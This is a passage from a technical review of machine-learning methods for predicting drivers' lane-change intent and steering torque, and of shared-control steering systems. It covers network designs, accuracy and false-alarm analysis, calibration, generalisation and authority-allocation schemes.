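A mirror glance can therefore still count when the driver starts to steer 2.5 seconds later. If the glance raises one number in the state and z then stays at 0.005, 47% of the increase remains after 150 steps, compared with 5% if z stays at 0.02. Training changes the weights to reduce the errors, and nobody assigns a number in the state to mirror glances, so the result is rarely easy to interpret.

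Yan and colleagues describe a layer with 180 units. If that means a hidden state of 180 numbers, the layer has about 100,000 weights, which is a lot to learn from 432 lane changes. "Units" could also refer to the 180 time steps, in which case the network may be much smaller.

The GRU's advantage is that it is simpler than the LSTM, which has a separate memory cell as well as a hidden state. Chung and colleagues compared the two on recorded music and raw speech, using networks of roughly equal size. Both clearly beat a simple recurrent network on speech, but neither was consistently better than the other.

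### From the state to a yes or no

After the last time step, the network has to turn its state into one answer. Yan and colleagues' paper leaves out the formula, but the standard one for a yes-or-no question is

p = σ(w · h_180 + b)

The network multiplies each number in the final state by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the total to a value p between 0 and 1. A total of 0.4 gives p = 0.60, and a total of −1.2 gives p = 0.23. The usual training penalty is largest for confident mistakes. When the correct answer is yes, the penalty is −ln p, which is 0.51 for the first output and 1.46 for the second.

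The intent estimate is the probability p. The system compares p with a threshold, often 0.5, and outputs 1 or 0. Lowering the threshold detects lane changes sooner and misses fewer of them, but also produces more false detections. The right threshold depends on which error does more harm, whereas overall accuracy (94.8% on Yan and colleagues' test samples) counts both errors equally.

The network estimates whether the driver intends to change lanes, but not in which direction. That is enough on the simulator's two-lane expressway, where a car can only move into the other lane. On a three-lane road, the network would need separate outputs for left, right and staying in lane.

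### Predicting the driver's torque

A yes-or-no intent estimate doesn't capture how sharply the driver will steer, or a driver's preference for staying 30 cm left of the lane centre. Other researchers therefore train models to predict the driver's steering torque over the next fraction of a second. The system can compare this forecast with the torque it plans to apply. If the forecast is 1 Nm to the left and the plan is 1 Nm to the right, the two will conflict, and a larger difference means a more serious conflict.

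Models that predict the driver's torque need no labels beyond the recording, because it already contains the torque the driver went on to apply. Researchers usually score them by root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error, which gives a typical error in newton-metres.

Zhou and colleagues put a convolutional neural network (CNN) in front of a GRU. The CNN slides small filters along the readings, and each filter responds to a local pattern, such as a quick rise in steering angle. The GRU layers then process these patterns in time order. The inputs are the car's position and heading relative to the lane, the steering-wheel angle, and the assistance torque, which affects how hard drivers push. The model uses ten past readings, taken 16.7 ms apart, to predict the next ten, a prediction horizon of 167 ms.

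Eighteen people drove a fixed double lane change at 50 km/h in a simulator, sometimes while adding numbers as a distraction. Twelve supplied the training data and six the test data. The model's prediction error was 0.21 to 0.24 Nm depending on the condition, 27% to 33% lower than a plain GRU network's. This error is still about as large as the 0.2 Nm takeover threshold in George and colleagues' simulator. In a check on one driver, the error was 0.18 Nm with five past readings and 0.33 Nm with twenty, so the last tenth of a second or so seems to contain most of what a model needs to predict the next sixth of a second.

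*Driver Steering Behaviour Modelling Based on Neuromuscular Dynamics and Multi-Task Time-Series Transformer* (Xing, Hu and colleagues, 2024) added muscle signals from ten electrodes on the upper body and arms. The muscle signals preceded the torque by about 200 ms on average, so the researchers set the model to predict the next 200 ms from the last 200 ms of muscle activity and torque. The model also identifies which of three hand positions the driver is using. Twenty-one men took part, steering with both hands and then with the right hand alone.

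The torque errors were 0.040 Nm with two hands and 0.056 Nm with one, much smaller than Zhou and colleagues'. The model recognised the hand position 97% of the time with two hands and 90% with one. Learning both tasks together helped, since a similar network that predicted only the two-handed torque had an error of 0.090 Nm.

The error is low at least partly because the task was steady back-and-forth steering, with each wave lasting four seconds. If the waves were perfectly smooth and had roughly the same torque, extending the current trend in a straight line for 200 ms would be off by only about 0.03 Nm, although human steering is less smooth.

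*Hybrid Human-Centric Haptic Shared Control* (Harmankaya, 2023), a Delft master's thesis written at Toyota, develops the idea into a working controller for lane keeping. The model is a bidirectional LSTM, which processes the past half-second forwards and backwards, then predicts the torque now and at four points over the next 0.4 seconds. The data came from 14 hours of driving by seven people in the middle lane of a simulated motorway at 100 km/h. The model's average accuracy, a score for how closely the predicted torque matches the recorded torque, was 73.4%.

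Harmankaya deliberately chose a less accurate final model to make the steering smoother. A version with more inputs and longer training reached 96.3% accuracy, but it also reproduced the many tiny corrections people make while steering, so the wheel felt jerky when the motor applied its predictions as torque. Feedback from expert drivers suggested that smoothness mattered more than accuracy.

The controller plans its own torque over the same 0.4 seconds by searching for the plan with the lowest total cost. In simplified form, the cost at each moment is

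cost = lane error + w × (planned torque − predicted driver torque)² + penalty for abrupt changes

A larger weight w moves the planned torque closer to the driver's predicted torque. If following the lane centre alone required 1.0 Nm and the model predicted 0.4 Nm, equal weights would give about 0.7 Nm.

This model's inputs are the car's position and angle in the lane and the curve of the road ahead, none of which measures the driver directly. Its forecast therefore describes what the seven drivers, who were all keeping their lane, tended to do in a given spot. When a driver starts to overtake, a model like this is likely to predict the torque that would steer the car back into its lane.

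Torque models also predict over much shorter distances than Yan and colleagues' network. At 70 km/h, a car travels 58 m in three seconds and about 3 m in 167 ms. A torque forecast can help a motor follow a driver who is already steering, but it comes too late to prepare for a lane change.

### What transformers have added

A GRU has to carry everything it keeps through a single state, step by step. A transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, keeps all the time steps available and calculates how relevant each one is to each of the others. This operation is called attention:

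attention = softmax(Q Kᵀ / √m) V

Each time step produces three lists of numbers, a query, a key and a value, which make up the rows of Q, K and V. Multiplying a query by a key gives a relevance score, and dividing by √m, where m is the length of the lists, keeps the scores in a manageable range. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. For example, scores of 2, 0 and 0 become weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The output is the weighted average of the values. A glance 2.5 seconds ago can therefore affect the result directly, without passing through 150 updates. Attention alone ignores the order of the steps, so designers add a code for each step's position.

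Much of the recent transformer work on lane changes predicts the behavior of surrounding vehicles, such as whether a car in the next lane is about to cut in. These models use positions and speeds because they cannot observe the other driver's head, hands or pedals. They can learn from far more data than a simulator provides, but their results do not show how well a car could infer its own driver's intent.

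De Cristofaro, Hofbaur and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Lane Change Intentions of Human Drivers*, compared an LSTM, a CNN and a transformer on drone recordings of more than 110,000 vehicles on German motorways. Each network used one to three seconds of motion from a vehicle and up to eight neighbours to predict whether the vehicle would change lanes to the left, to the right or not at all within a set time. For each recorded lane change, the researchers picked a random moment within that time before the crossing, so the networks had to recognise manoeuvres at every stage, not just at a fixed interval before the crossing. The table gives the accuracy of each network's best overall version with two seconds of motion as input.

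| Maximum time before the crossing | LSTM | CNN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 94.4% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| 4 s | 89.6% | 91.2% | 92.5% |
| 5 s | 81.0% | 86.0% | 87.8% |
| 6 s | 78.5% | 81.4% | 83.9% |

The transformer beats the CNN only at the longer horizons, and never by more than a few points. The horizon matters far more than the type of network. Lengthening it from three seconds to six lowers the transformer's score by about 13 points. Giving the networks three seconds of motion instead of one did not consistently improve their results.

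Later papers change the transformer's input or training data. *Dynamic Graph Neural Network for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction and Driving Intent Recognition* (2026) adds a network that represents vehicles as points and their relations as links, which raised average accuracy from 90.5% to 92.9% on one set of motorway recordings. In *Lane Change Intention Prediction of two distinct Populations using a Transformer*, De Cristofaro, Lex and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on German and Hong Kong motorway data together and reached 86.8% accuracy, compared with 85.4% when they trained it for a single place.

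For the car's own driver, the evidence for transformers is mixed. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, a plain transformer had errors of 0.28 to 0.33 Nm, worse than a combined CNN and GRU in every condition. Xing and colleagues' muscle-signal model is a transformer, but its advantage came from learning hand position and torque together. The single-task transformer did worse than a plain GRU on two-handed torque.

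Karuppasamy, Gangisetty and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer and Understandable Driver Intention Prediction*, used video of the road ahead and video from gaze-tracking glasses to sort clips into seven manoeuvres, including lane changes, turns and stopping. A CNN classified 74.8% of the test clips correctly, and two transformers classified 72.5% and 64.0% correctly. The test set held about 157 clips, so the CNN got about four more right than the better transformer.

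Transformers did better than CNNs when the network also had to give reasons, such as "a left turn coming ahead". With the study's additions to both designs, the transformer chose the right reasons 31% of the time and the CNN 28%. Scores that low are a poor basis for explaining the car's behaviour to a driver. For a steering system, the more useful result may be that adding gaze data raised the CNN's accuracy in predicting the manoeuvre from 68% to about 74%.

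Alosaimi, Alhamdan and colleagues (2026), in *Mind2Drive*, tried to predict intent before the driver's hands moved by recording brain activity through 16 scalp electrodes. Four people each drove the same 9 km route on public roads in Durham eight times. The researchers used the car's motion to label the data as straight ahead, turning left or turning right. They trained the networks to predict by pairing the brain signals at each moment with the label from 0.1 to 1 second later. Of the 12 networks they compared, some with attention, a CNN was the most accurate at 0.907, and performance hardly fell as the prediction horizon grew to one second.

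That stability is not very surprising, because a turn at a junction lasts several seconds. Even with a one-second shift, the car is already turning at most of the moments labeled as turning. The signals could also contain traces of the driver's eye, head and arm movements, since electrodes on the scalp also pick up muscle activity. Removing such traces from the recordings made the predictions worse.

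## How far the estimates can be trusted outside the experiment

Designers usually test a lane-change model on recordings of a few people, often in one simulator. In a production car, the same model would run for thousands of hours with drivers who were never recorded. Yan and colleagues' network is a useful case because they later connected it to a steering motor.

### What the 94.8% measures

The 94.8% accuracy comes from about 2,200 test samples from three of the nine participants. The training samples came from the same group, so the network had almost certainly learned from earlier driving by those three. It could have learned how long each of them looks in the mirror and which side of the lane they favour. The test therefore measures how well the network predicts familiar drivers in the same simulator.

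The test was also smaller than its 2,200 samples suggest. The nine drivers made 48 lane changes each on average, so the test probably covered no more than about 140 lane changes. About 114 of the 2,200 predictions were wrong, and the paper does not divide them into missed and false lane changes. Accuracy alone can't show how many lane changes the network missed. If one sample in ten preceded a lane change, a network that always predicted lane keeping would score 90%.

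### An hour on the motorway

Lane changes are rare in ordinary driving, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms. Suppose the network makes one decision per second for an hour, and the driver changes lanes 12 times. If the correct answer is yes during a three-second window for each lane change, 36 of the 3,600 decisions should be yes. Suppose also that the network is right 94.8% of the time both within those windows and outside them, although the two rates could differ widely and still give the same overall accuracy.

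The network then detects 34 of the 36 positive seconds (36 × 0.948) and gives false alarms in 185 of the other 3,564 (3,564 × 0.052). Only 34 of its 219 alarms, or about 16%, are right. A useless network that never predicted a lane change would be right 99% of the time.

The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how often people change lanes. Yan and colleagues' later experiment with the motor had four lane changes in 8 km, or about 35 an hour at 70 km/h. At that rate, 35% of the alarms would be correct. With 12 lane changes an hour, the network would have to be right in about 99% of the lane-keeping seconds for half of its alarms to be correct.

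Many studies avoid the problem by balancing their data. De Cristofaro and colleagues discarded lane-keeping samples until they had as many as lane changes, so a network could not score well by always predicting lane keeping. But this means half of their test samples precede a lane change, compared with 1% of the seconds in the example. On the same assumptions, their transformer, which scored 96.7%, would still give about 118 false alarms an hour.

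The simplest remedy is to act only after several positive decisions in a row. The table shows the effect this would have if errors were independent.

| Positive decisions required | Lane changes detected, out of 12 | False alarms per hour | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 185 | none |
| 2 | 11.3 | 10 | 1 s |
| 3 | 10.2 | 0.5 | 2 s |

In the six-second lane change used earlier, the three-second window opens as the driver starts to steer. A system that waits for three positive decisions would respond at least two seconds later, less than a second before the centre of the car reaches the line. Until it responded, the motor would keep pulling towards the old lane.

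The gain is also smaller than the table suggests, because successive errors are not independent. The network uses the last three seconds of readings, so two decisions a second apart share two-thirds of their data, and one misleading glance can affect three decisions in a row. If every false alarm lasted three seconds, there would be about 62 an hour, and requiring three positives would remove none. The real rate under that rule is between 0.5 and 62 an hour. Raising the decision threshold involves a similar trade-off.

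### Filtering the estimate over time

A recursive Bayesian filter is a more flexible way to demand repeated evidence. It works like a hidden Markov model, and before weighing each new reading it allows for the chance, left out of the earlier example, that the driver has changed their mind:

new probability of X ∝ (likelihood of the reading under X) × sum over Y of (chance of switching from Y to X) × (old probability of Y)

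The symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose the filter gives a lane change a probability of 0.90. Between readings, a driver has a 2% chance of abandoning a lane change and a 1% chance of starting one. Accounting for these chances lowers the probability to 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.88. The next reading is a stray one, five times as likely during lane keeping as during a lane change. A classifier that used only this reading, with no prior preference, would give the lane change a probability of 0.17 and switch its answer. The filter drops only to 0.60. A second such reading would lower it to 0.23, so the filter changes its answer after two contrary readings instead of one.

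*Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti, 2026) applied this filter to drone recordings of German motorways, with three possible states (changing left, changing right and staying in lane). The likelihoods came from decision trees trained to classify single moments. The filter's output changed about a third less often than that of similar trees that received the last 0.4 seconds of readings at once, and accuracy was comparable, at around 94%. The filter takes a tiny fraction of a millisecond per reading on a laptop, so computing time is no obstacle.

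Kılınç and colleagues also measured how early the methods detected a lane change, using a threshold that allowed false alarms for 5% of the vehicles that stayed in their lane. When a single crossing of the threshold counted as a detection, the filter made little difference. When the estimate had to stay above the threshold until the vehicle crossed the lane line, the methods detected more lane changes with the filter, at lead times of up to about three seconds. The second test matters more for a steering motor, because an estimate that keeps rising above and falling below the threshold could make the motor pull one way and then the other.

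Each vehicle was in view for only about 400 m on average, so a 5% false alarm rate means roughly one every 8 km, or 12 an hour at 100 km/h.

Filtering also helps when sensors fail. In one version of the method, when all the signals dropped out in bursts, accuracy was about 65% with no memory and about 85% with a filter that used the previous 3.2 seconds of data. Filtering helps less with persistent errors. If a dozing driver drifts steadily to the left, each reading fits a lane change and raises the filter's estimated probability of one.

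### When 80% means 80%

A probability is more useful to a steering system than a yes or no, because the system can help a little when it is unsure. But this works only if the probabilities are calibrated, which means that a lane change follows on about 80% of the occasions when the model gives 0.8. Researchers often measure the mismatch by expected calibration error. They sort the predictions into bins, such as 0.7 to 0.8, and calculate

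ECE = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |average prediction − observed frequency|

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 on 100 occasions, 70 of which lead to a lane change, and 0.1 on 300 occasions, 30 of which do. The 0.1 predictions are perfectly calibrated and the 0.9 predictions are off by 0.2, so the average error, weighted by group size, is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. This average is small even though the model is seriously overconfident in the predictions most likely to set off the motor.

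Neural networks are often badly calibrated, meaning that their confidence does not match how often they are right. *Is my Driver Observation Model Overconfident?* (2022) found a large gap between the two in networks that recognise what a driver is doing. Temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw score by a constant before converting it to a probability, reduced the gap considerably. With a constant of 2, for example, a raw score of 2 gives a probability of 0.73 instead of 0.88. Using a second network to choose the scaling for each input reduced the gap further.

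Kılınç and colleagues' filter had a fairly low error of 0.056 before correction. Isotonic regression, which replaces each raw probability with the frequency observed in held-out data while keeping the probabilities in order, cut the error to 0.022 without lowering accuracy. The uncorrected filter was underconfident in places. When it gave a lane change a probability of 0.2 to 0.4, drivers changed lanes considerably more often than that.

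Those corrected probabilities apply to a test set of about 480 moments, two-thirds of which preceded a lane change. Lane changes are much rarer on the road, so the same output there implies a much lower probability. An output of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. The odds in the test set were already 2 to 1, so the evidence only doubled them. In the hour of driving above, the starting odds are 1 to 99, and doubling them gives a probability of about 2%. The model would have to output about 0.995 before a lane change was as likely as not.

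A designer can correct for this by recalculating the odds, but needs to know how often this driver changes lanes on this kind of road. That rate may differ by a factor of ten between a commuter in a queue and a driver overtaking lorries.

### Drivers the model has never met

A stricter test uses drivers who are not in the training data. *BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with 162 hours of everyday driving by 150 people whose cars had Level 2 assistance. The models were trained on 104 drivers, tuned on 26 and tested on the other 20. They predicted, three seconds ahead, when drivers would switch the assistance on and when they would take back control, but did not predict lane changes.

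The study scores models by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how many events a model detects and how many of its positive predictions are correct. Random guessing scores about the same as the share of positive samples, which is about 0.15 for switching the assistance on. On that task, a model based on decision trees scored 0.24 with unfamiliar drivers, while similar models scored about 0.46 on later trips by drivers they had trained on. Nearly all the drivers used their own cars, so a new driver usually meant a new car too. But scores were higher in tests on unfamiliar car models than in tests on unfamiliar drivers, so the change of driver was harder to handle than the change of car.

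At one false alarm per hour, the best models detected 7% of the occasions when drivers switched the assistance on and 28% of those when they took back control. Takeovers were easier to detect because the models had data on the driver's braking and steering. When the pedal and steering signals were removed and each recording ended at least a second before the driver acted, the score for takeovers fell from 0.48 to 0.06, barely above the 0.035 expected from guessing. Adding road video, the driver's posture and up to a minute of earlier driving did not help much.

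A lane change may be easier to anticipate than a takeover because drivers usually check their mirrors first. Still, the result is a reason to be careful with scores like Yan and colleagues' 94.8%, which a network could reach largely by recognising lane changes already under way.

Accuracy also varies between drivers, which an average doesn't show. Wei, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA-DZ*, predicted whether drivers approaching a traffic light would stop or continue when it turned yellow, using data from the three seconds before the change. Twenty people made 961 approaches in a simulator. The model was right 93.3% of the time when the researchers split the approaches randomly between training and testing, and 90.2% when they tested it on one driver at a time, leaving that driver out of the training data. In the second test, it was right about all 47 approaches by one driver but only 31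 of 47 (66%) by another. The accuracy a car buyer gets may therefore be far from the average.

The held-out drivers were not entirely new to the model, because it received a profile of each one that an AI model had written from records of their past driving. A car could build such a profile of its owner, but not of someone who had just picked up a hire car.

### Another country's roads

De Cristofaro, Lex and colleagues also tested their transformer on roads it had not been trained on. The model used one second of motion to predict whether a vehicle would change lanes within four seconds. They mirrored the Hong Kong data because traffic there drives on the left.

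| Training data | Accuracy in Germany | Accuracy in Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 85.4% | 71.9% |
| Hong Kong | 82.0% | 75.6% |
| Both | 86.3% | 76.0% |

The paper's main result is that a network trained in Germany scored 85.4% on German traffic but 71.9% on Hong Kong traffic. A network trained in Hong Kong reached only 75.6% there, so most of the drop comes from the Hong Kong data being harder to predict. Training in the other location lowered the score by 3.7 points in Hong Kong and 3.5 in Germany. Hong Kong traffic was slower on average, so the researchers repeated the test with only vehicles travelling at 20 to 30 m/s. The German-trained network still scored far lower in Hong Kong than in Germany, at 71.6% against 86.8%.

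Training on both sets removed the penalty, so a manufacturer could sell one model in both places if it had recordings from both. The abstract gives 86.8% as the result of this mixed training, but in the results section that figure is for the German-trained network in the test at similar speeds.

These networks predict the behavior of surrounding vehicles. A model of the car's own driver would also have to account for differences in how people use their mirrors and turn signals.

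### When the motor changes the signals

Using a model trained on unassisted driving to control a motor creates another difficulty, because the motor changes the model's inputs. Yan and colleagues apparently recorded their training data without assistance. The motor affects three of their network's six inputs: the steering-wheel angle, the car's yaw angle and its distance from the adjacent lane.

In the overtaking case, the lane-keeping motor resists as the driver begins to steer left, so the same effort turns the wheel less. If the resistance reduced the wheel angle by 40%, the driver would take one second to reach the 1.9° that an unassisted driver reaches in half a second. The network would then detect the lane change later, and the motor would resist for longer.

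A false lane-change prediction can reinforce itself. Suppose the driver glances left and drifts slightly, and the network predicts a lane change. The motor starts to steer left, and the car turns and approaches the next lane, as in a real lane change. Those movements enter the network's next three-second window and make the prediction look correct. A driver with a loose grip might do little to contradict it.

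Several experiments show that assistance changes the signals. When Yan and colleagues tested the complete system on 12 people, strong assistance made the wheel turn faster during lane changes than in unaided driving. Five of the six assistance settings shortened the manoeuvre, and the cars wandered less within their lane. In the earlier study of forearm muscles, drivers' torque fell by almost half under strong guidance. Wang and colleagues' 2020 review of shared control also cites evidence that the link between where drivers look and how they steer weakens as the automation takes a larger share of control. Glances would then be a less reliable clue for a network that has learned to expect steering soon after them.

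How much the assistance alters the signals depends on its design. Nishimura and colleagues reported that their system made lane changes smoother without significantly affecting driver torque or steering-wheel angle. Its motor weakened when it opposed the driver's steering and left the driver to make the lane change, so it had less opportunity to alter those signals.

No one seems to have published a measurement of how much accuracy an intent model loses while the motor it controls is running. Yan and colleagues did not report the network's accuracy again with the assistance on. They show one case in which the network wrongly predicted a lane change and the system recovered, but they give no count of such errors.

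Repeating the original test would not answer the question, because its labels record only whether the car crossed the line. A false alarm would count as a correct prediction if the motor pulled the car across against the driver's wishes. Researchers would need to know what the driver intended, for example by telling each participant beforehand when to change lanes and when to stay.

One remedy is to train on driving with the assistance on. The takeover data in *BATON* come from assisted driving, so Wang and colleagues' takeover models do not have this mismatch, although 96% of the recorded transitions come from a single assistance configuration. Another remedy is to give the model the assistance torque as an input, as Zhou and colleagues did for torque prediction, so that it can learn to separate the motor's effect from the driver's. Either way, the training data reflect how drivers respond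 to one motor setting. If engineers later make the assistance stronger, drivers will steer differently again, and the engineers will at least have to repeat the test.

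## From intent estimate to torque on the steering wheel

The controller that Yan and colleagues built converts an intent estimate, which is a number between 0 and 1, into a torque command for the steering motor, in newton-metres. It chooses a path for the car, calculates the torque that would keep the car on that path, and then scales the torque.

### A path into the next lane

While the driver stays in the lane, the path is the lane centre. The controller switches to a path into the next lane if the network predicts a lane change and a separate check finds that the driver and the motor are not already working against each other. After the lane change, it returns to lane keeping in the new lane.

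The length of the path depends on the car's speed at the moment of detection:

L = v × ΔT

Here v is the speed and ΔT is the planned duration of the lane change. Durations of 4, 6 and 8 seconds were tested.

The path is a fifth-order Bézier curve, a smooth curve whose shape depends on six control points. It starts at the first point and ends at the last, and the other four bend it towards themselves. Suppose the points are evenly spaced along the road, with the first three on the centre line of the old lane and the last three on that of the new one. The curve then simplifies to

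y = W × (10s³ − 15s⁴ + 6s⁵)

where y is the sideways distance, W is the lane width and s is the fraction of the path completed. Engineers call this a minimum-jerk path because it keeps changes in sideways acceleration as gentle as possible for a given distance and time. Its peak sideways acceleration is 5.77 × W / ΔT², so halving the duration makes the peak four times as high. The table applies this to a 3.5 m lane at 70 km/h, with the same wheelbase and steering ratio as in the earlier table of steering signals.

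| Planned duration | Path length | Peak sideways acceleration | Peak steering-wheel angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 78 m | 1.26 m/s² | 7.8° |
| 6 s | 117 m | 0.56 m/s² | 3.4° |
| 8 s | 156 m | 0.32 m/s² | 1.9° |

The controller fixes the path length when it detects the lane change, but drivers often speed up to overtake. If the driver immediately accelerates to 80 km/h, the car covers the 117 m in 5.25 seconds instead of 6, and the peak lateral acceleration rises to 0.73 m/s².

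A late estimate causes more trouble. Suppose the network detects the lane change one second after the driver begins to steer, and the planner then starts a six-second path from the lane centre. A driver also following a six-second path would be 1.21 m from the old lane centre 1.5 seconds later, while the planned path would be only 0.36 m from it. The motor would pull the car back towards the old lane even though the estimate is correct. Planners can avoid this by starting the path from the car's actual position and sideways speed.

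### The torque that follows the path

The controller compares the car with a single point on the path some way ahead, much as a driver looks up the road. In slightly simplified notation, the torque it computes is

T_full = I × α + b × ω + K × θ − T_preview + T_resist

T_preview = K_y × e_y + K_d × (rate of change of e_θ) + K_θ × θ + K_s × (slip angle)

As in the torque balance, I and b are the steering system's inertia and damping, and α and ω are the steering wheel's angular acceleration and speed. The wheel's angle is θ, and T_resist covers friction and the self-aligning torque from the tyres. All terms except T_preview compensate for the steering system's own resistance.

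T_preview is the term that steers the car. Yan and colleagues describe it as an estimate of the torque a person would apply while watching the point ahead. It depends on the sideways error e_y, how quickly the angular error e_θ is changing, the wheel angle, and the front tyres' slip angle, which is the angle between where they point and where they travel. Each constant K in the second line sets how strongly the motor reacts to one of these quantities. If the errors are measured from the path to the car, subtracting T_preview pulls the car back towards the path.

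Following a path also avoids a jolt. If the target jumped from one lane centre to the other, the sideways error would instantly change by 3.5 m. If the controller looks 0.7 seconds ahead, as the Delft lane-keeping system did, a new six-second path has moved only 5 cm sideways at that point, and a four-second path has moved 14 cm.

The last step scales the result:

T_assist = g × T_full

The authority gain g falls smoothly towards 0 when the driver and the motor seem to be following different paths. In the "strong" version, g can reach 1, which is enough for the motor to steer the car by itself. In the "weak" version, g stays at or below 0.4. If following the path takes 1.5 Nm, the motor then supplies at most 0.6 Nm and the driver has to supply the rest.

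The driver can still influence the steering at a gain of 1 because the two torques add up on the wheel, and Yan and colleagues capped the motor's torque so that drivers could overpower it. *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025) describes a system for teaching advanced driving that can take full control. At its highest assistance level, the motor adds a second torque meant to cancel whatever the driver applies. This cancelling torque fades as the level drops from 100 to 60, and at 0 the driver feels only the torque from the road.

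### Twelve drivers in a simulator

To test the controller, Yan and colleagues recruited 12 people aged 20 to 35, ten of them men. Each drove an 8 km stretch of straight two-lane expressway seven times in a stationary simulator, once unaided and once with each combination of strong or weak torque and a 4, 6 or 8 second path. In each run they met slower cars four times and changed lanes about eight times, counting the return after overtaking.

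Both strong and weak torque significantly improved lane keeping over manual driving, but the difference between the two was not significant. The number of steering corrections per minute did not change.

The lane changes gave more varied results. The table shows only statistically significant differences from manual driving. Overshoot is how far the car strays from its intended position in the new lane before settling, and driver torque was measured over the whole run.

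| Assistance | Overshoot | Duration | Peak wheel angle | Driver torque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, 4 s | – | shorter | larger | higher |
| Strong, 6 s | – | shorter | – | – |
| Strong, 8 s | smaller | shorter | – | – |
| Weak, 4 s | – | shorter | – | – |
| Weak, 6 s | – | shorter | – | – |
| Weak, 8 s | larger | – | – | – |

The strong four-second setting made drivers work harder. The study's proposed explanation is that the motor turned the wheel faster than drivers expected, so they pushed back to slow it down. Conflicts between driver and motor were also more common with the four-second paths, especially just after a lane change.

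None of the settings differed significantly from manual driving on a standard workload questionnaire, although drivers' average ratings with strong torque and a six-second path were lower for every kind of load except frustration.

Yan and colleagues judged that setting the best, but their statistics support the strong eight-second path at least as well, which also shortened lane changes without raising driver torque and was the only setting that significantly reduced overshoot. The six-second path narrowly missed significance on overshoot (p = 0.051).

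Everyone drove the manual run first, so part of the improvement with assistance may come from practice. The statistical tests also treated about 660 lane changes from only 12 people as separate observations. Lane changes by the same person tend to be alike, so the p-values overstate how certain the results are.

The biggest limitation is that every assisted run used intent recognition. The experiment compared the whole system with no assistance, so it can't show how much the recognition contributed. Ordinary lane-keeping assistance also produces steadier lane keeping. Isolating the network's contribution would have required a run with the same motor and no recognition, and another in which the turn signal triggered the same paths.

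Tsoi, Mulder and Abbink's older Delft study suggests that a system can help with lane changes without a learned model. Yan and colleagues took their three durations from its design. According to *Buzz Buzz* (2026), the Delft design increased the torque on the wheel at the start of a lane change, but drivers kept their lane better than in manual driving and felt comfortable and in control.

### Varying the share instead of switching

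In this controller, the network's yes-or-no output changes the motor's target in a single step. Many other designs adjust the system's share of the steering continuously. The 2020 review of shared control by Wang and colleagues divides the methods for setting that share into rule-based and game-theoretic ones, and researchers have since also used reinforcement learning.

The most direct rule is a formula. In *A Novel Human–Machine Shared Control Strategy with Adaptive Authority Allocation* (2026), the system's share of control is the average of two factors. The first depends on how complex the traffic is and falls exponentially as the driver's command grows relative to the system's. The second depends on the driver's workload, which hidden Markov models estimate partly from eye tracking. This second factor is lowest when the driver has a moderate amount to watch for and rises when there is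 too much or too little.

The constants were chosen by hand and refined in pilot tests, and the final experiment had only three drivers. The abstract lists larger reductions in time to collision as a benefit, but a shorter time to collision normally means less room for error, so the safety result is hard to interpret. The formula also has no term for the driver's intended lane, so it cannot correct a wrong target.

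Fuzzy logic replaces the formula with if-then rules that can apply partially. Suppose a risk score of 0.6 counts as 40% "medium" and 60% "high", and the rules give the system a share of 0.3 at medium risk and 0.7 at high risk. The system's share is then 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.54. Engineers can write such rules without a precise model of the driver, but they still have to choose the categories and the numbers.

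### Steering as a game

Game theory treats the driver and the system as two players who each choose a torque, and each player has a cost to minimise. A simplified version for a single moment shows how this works. Suppose the overtaking driver wants a total torque of +1 Nm (left) and the system, still aiming for the old lane, is set to produce −1 Nm:

driver's cost = w_driver × (T_driver + T_assist − 1)² + T_driver²

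system's cost = w_system × (T_driver + T_assist + 1)² + T_assist²

The first term of each cost penalises missing the target and the second penalises effort. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can lower its cost by changing only its own torque. If both weights are 1, the driver applies +1 Nm and the system applies −1 Nm, so the torques cancel out. If both targets were +1 Nm, each would apply only 0.33 Nm.

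Shehmar, Taylor and Hashemi (2025), in *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover*, shift control between the players by changing these weights:

w_driver = a × w_max and w_system = (1 − a) × w_max

With w_max = 2, the stalemate corresponds to a = 0.5. Raising a to 0.9 gives +0.84 Nm from the driver and −0.31 Nm from the system, a total of 0.53 Nm to the left. The driver applies slightly less torque than in the stalemate and gets much more of the intended steering.

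Their method handles the transition from automation to the driver, as a goes from 0 to 1. In the adaptive version, the system keeps more control if the car strays from a reference path. In tests with people making standard lane changes, drivers deviated less from the path and used less effort than with transitions on a fixed schedule. But the reference path was known in advance. If the path still followed the old lane, the adaptive rule would treat a deliberate lane change as an error and give the system more control.

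*Adaptive Allocation of Steering Control Weights for Intelligent Vehicles* (2026) uses a Stackelberg game in which the driver leads, assuming the system will respond in its own best way. Fuzzy rules then set the system's share of control based on the risk around the car, the difference between the two steering commands, and the driver's state. The driver keeps more control when risk is low and disagreement is strong.

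Three people tested it on a steer-by-wire test bench at 20 m/s. According to the abstract, assistance cut their overshoot by 98.75%, 85.54% and 98.58%. The first driver's overshoot fell from 42 cm to about half a centimetre, a useful improvement, but the third driver's fell from 0.7 mm to 0.01 mm, a difference no driver could notice.

The researchers based the system's paths on how far each driver had travelled during earlier, unaided lane changes, so the system had information on both the manoeuvre and the driver's usual style. Even so, drivers steered harder at the start of assisted lane changes, which the researchers put down to a lack of trust.

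### HOCD, a learned share of the steering

*A Human-Oriented Cooperative Driving Approach* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) presents HOCD, a system that handles the driver's target separately from the system's share of control. When the driver indicates a lane change, for example with the turn signal, the system checks whether the manoeuvre is safe. If it is, a planner generates many possible paths, discards those that are too sharp or would cause a collision, and chooses the remaining path with the lowest total cost.

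One part of the cost measures agreement with the driver:

agreement cost = ∫ (l − l_target)² dt + ∫ (v − v_target)² dt

Here l is the car's sideways position, l_target is the centre of the lane the driver wants, and v and v_target are the actual and desired speeds. The other parts penalise jerk and slow manoeuvres.

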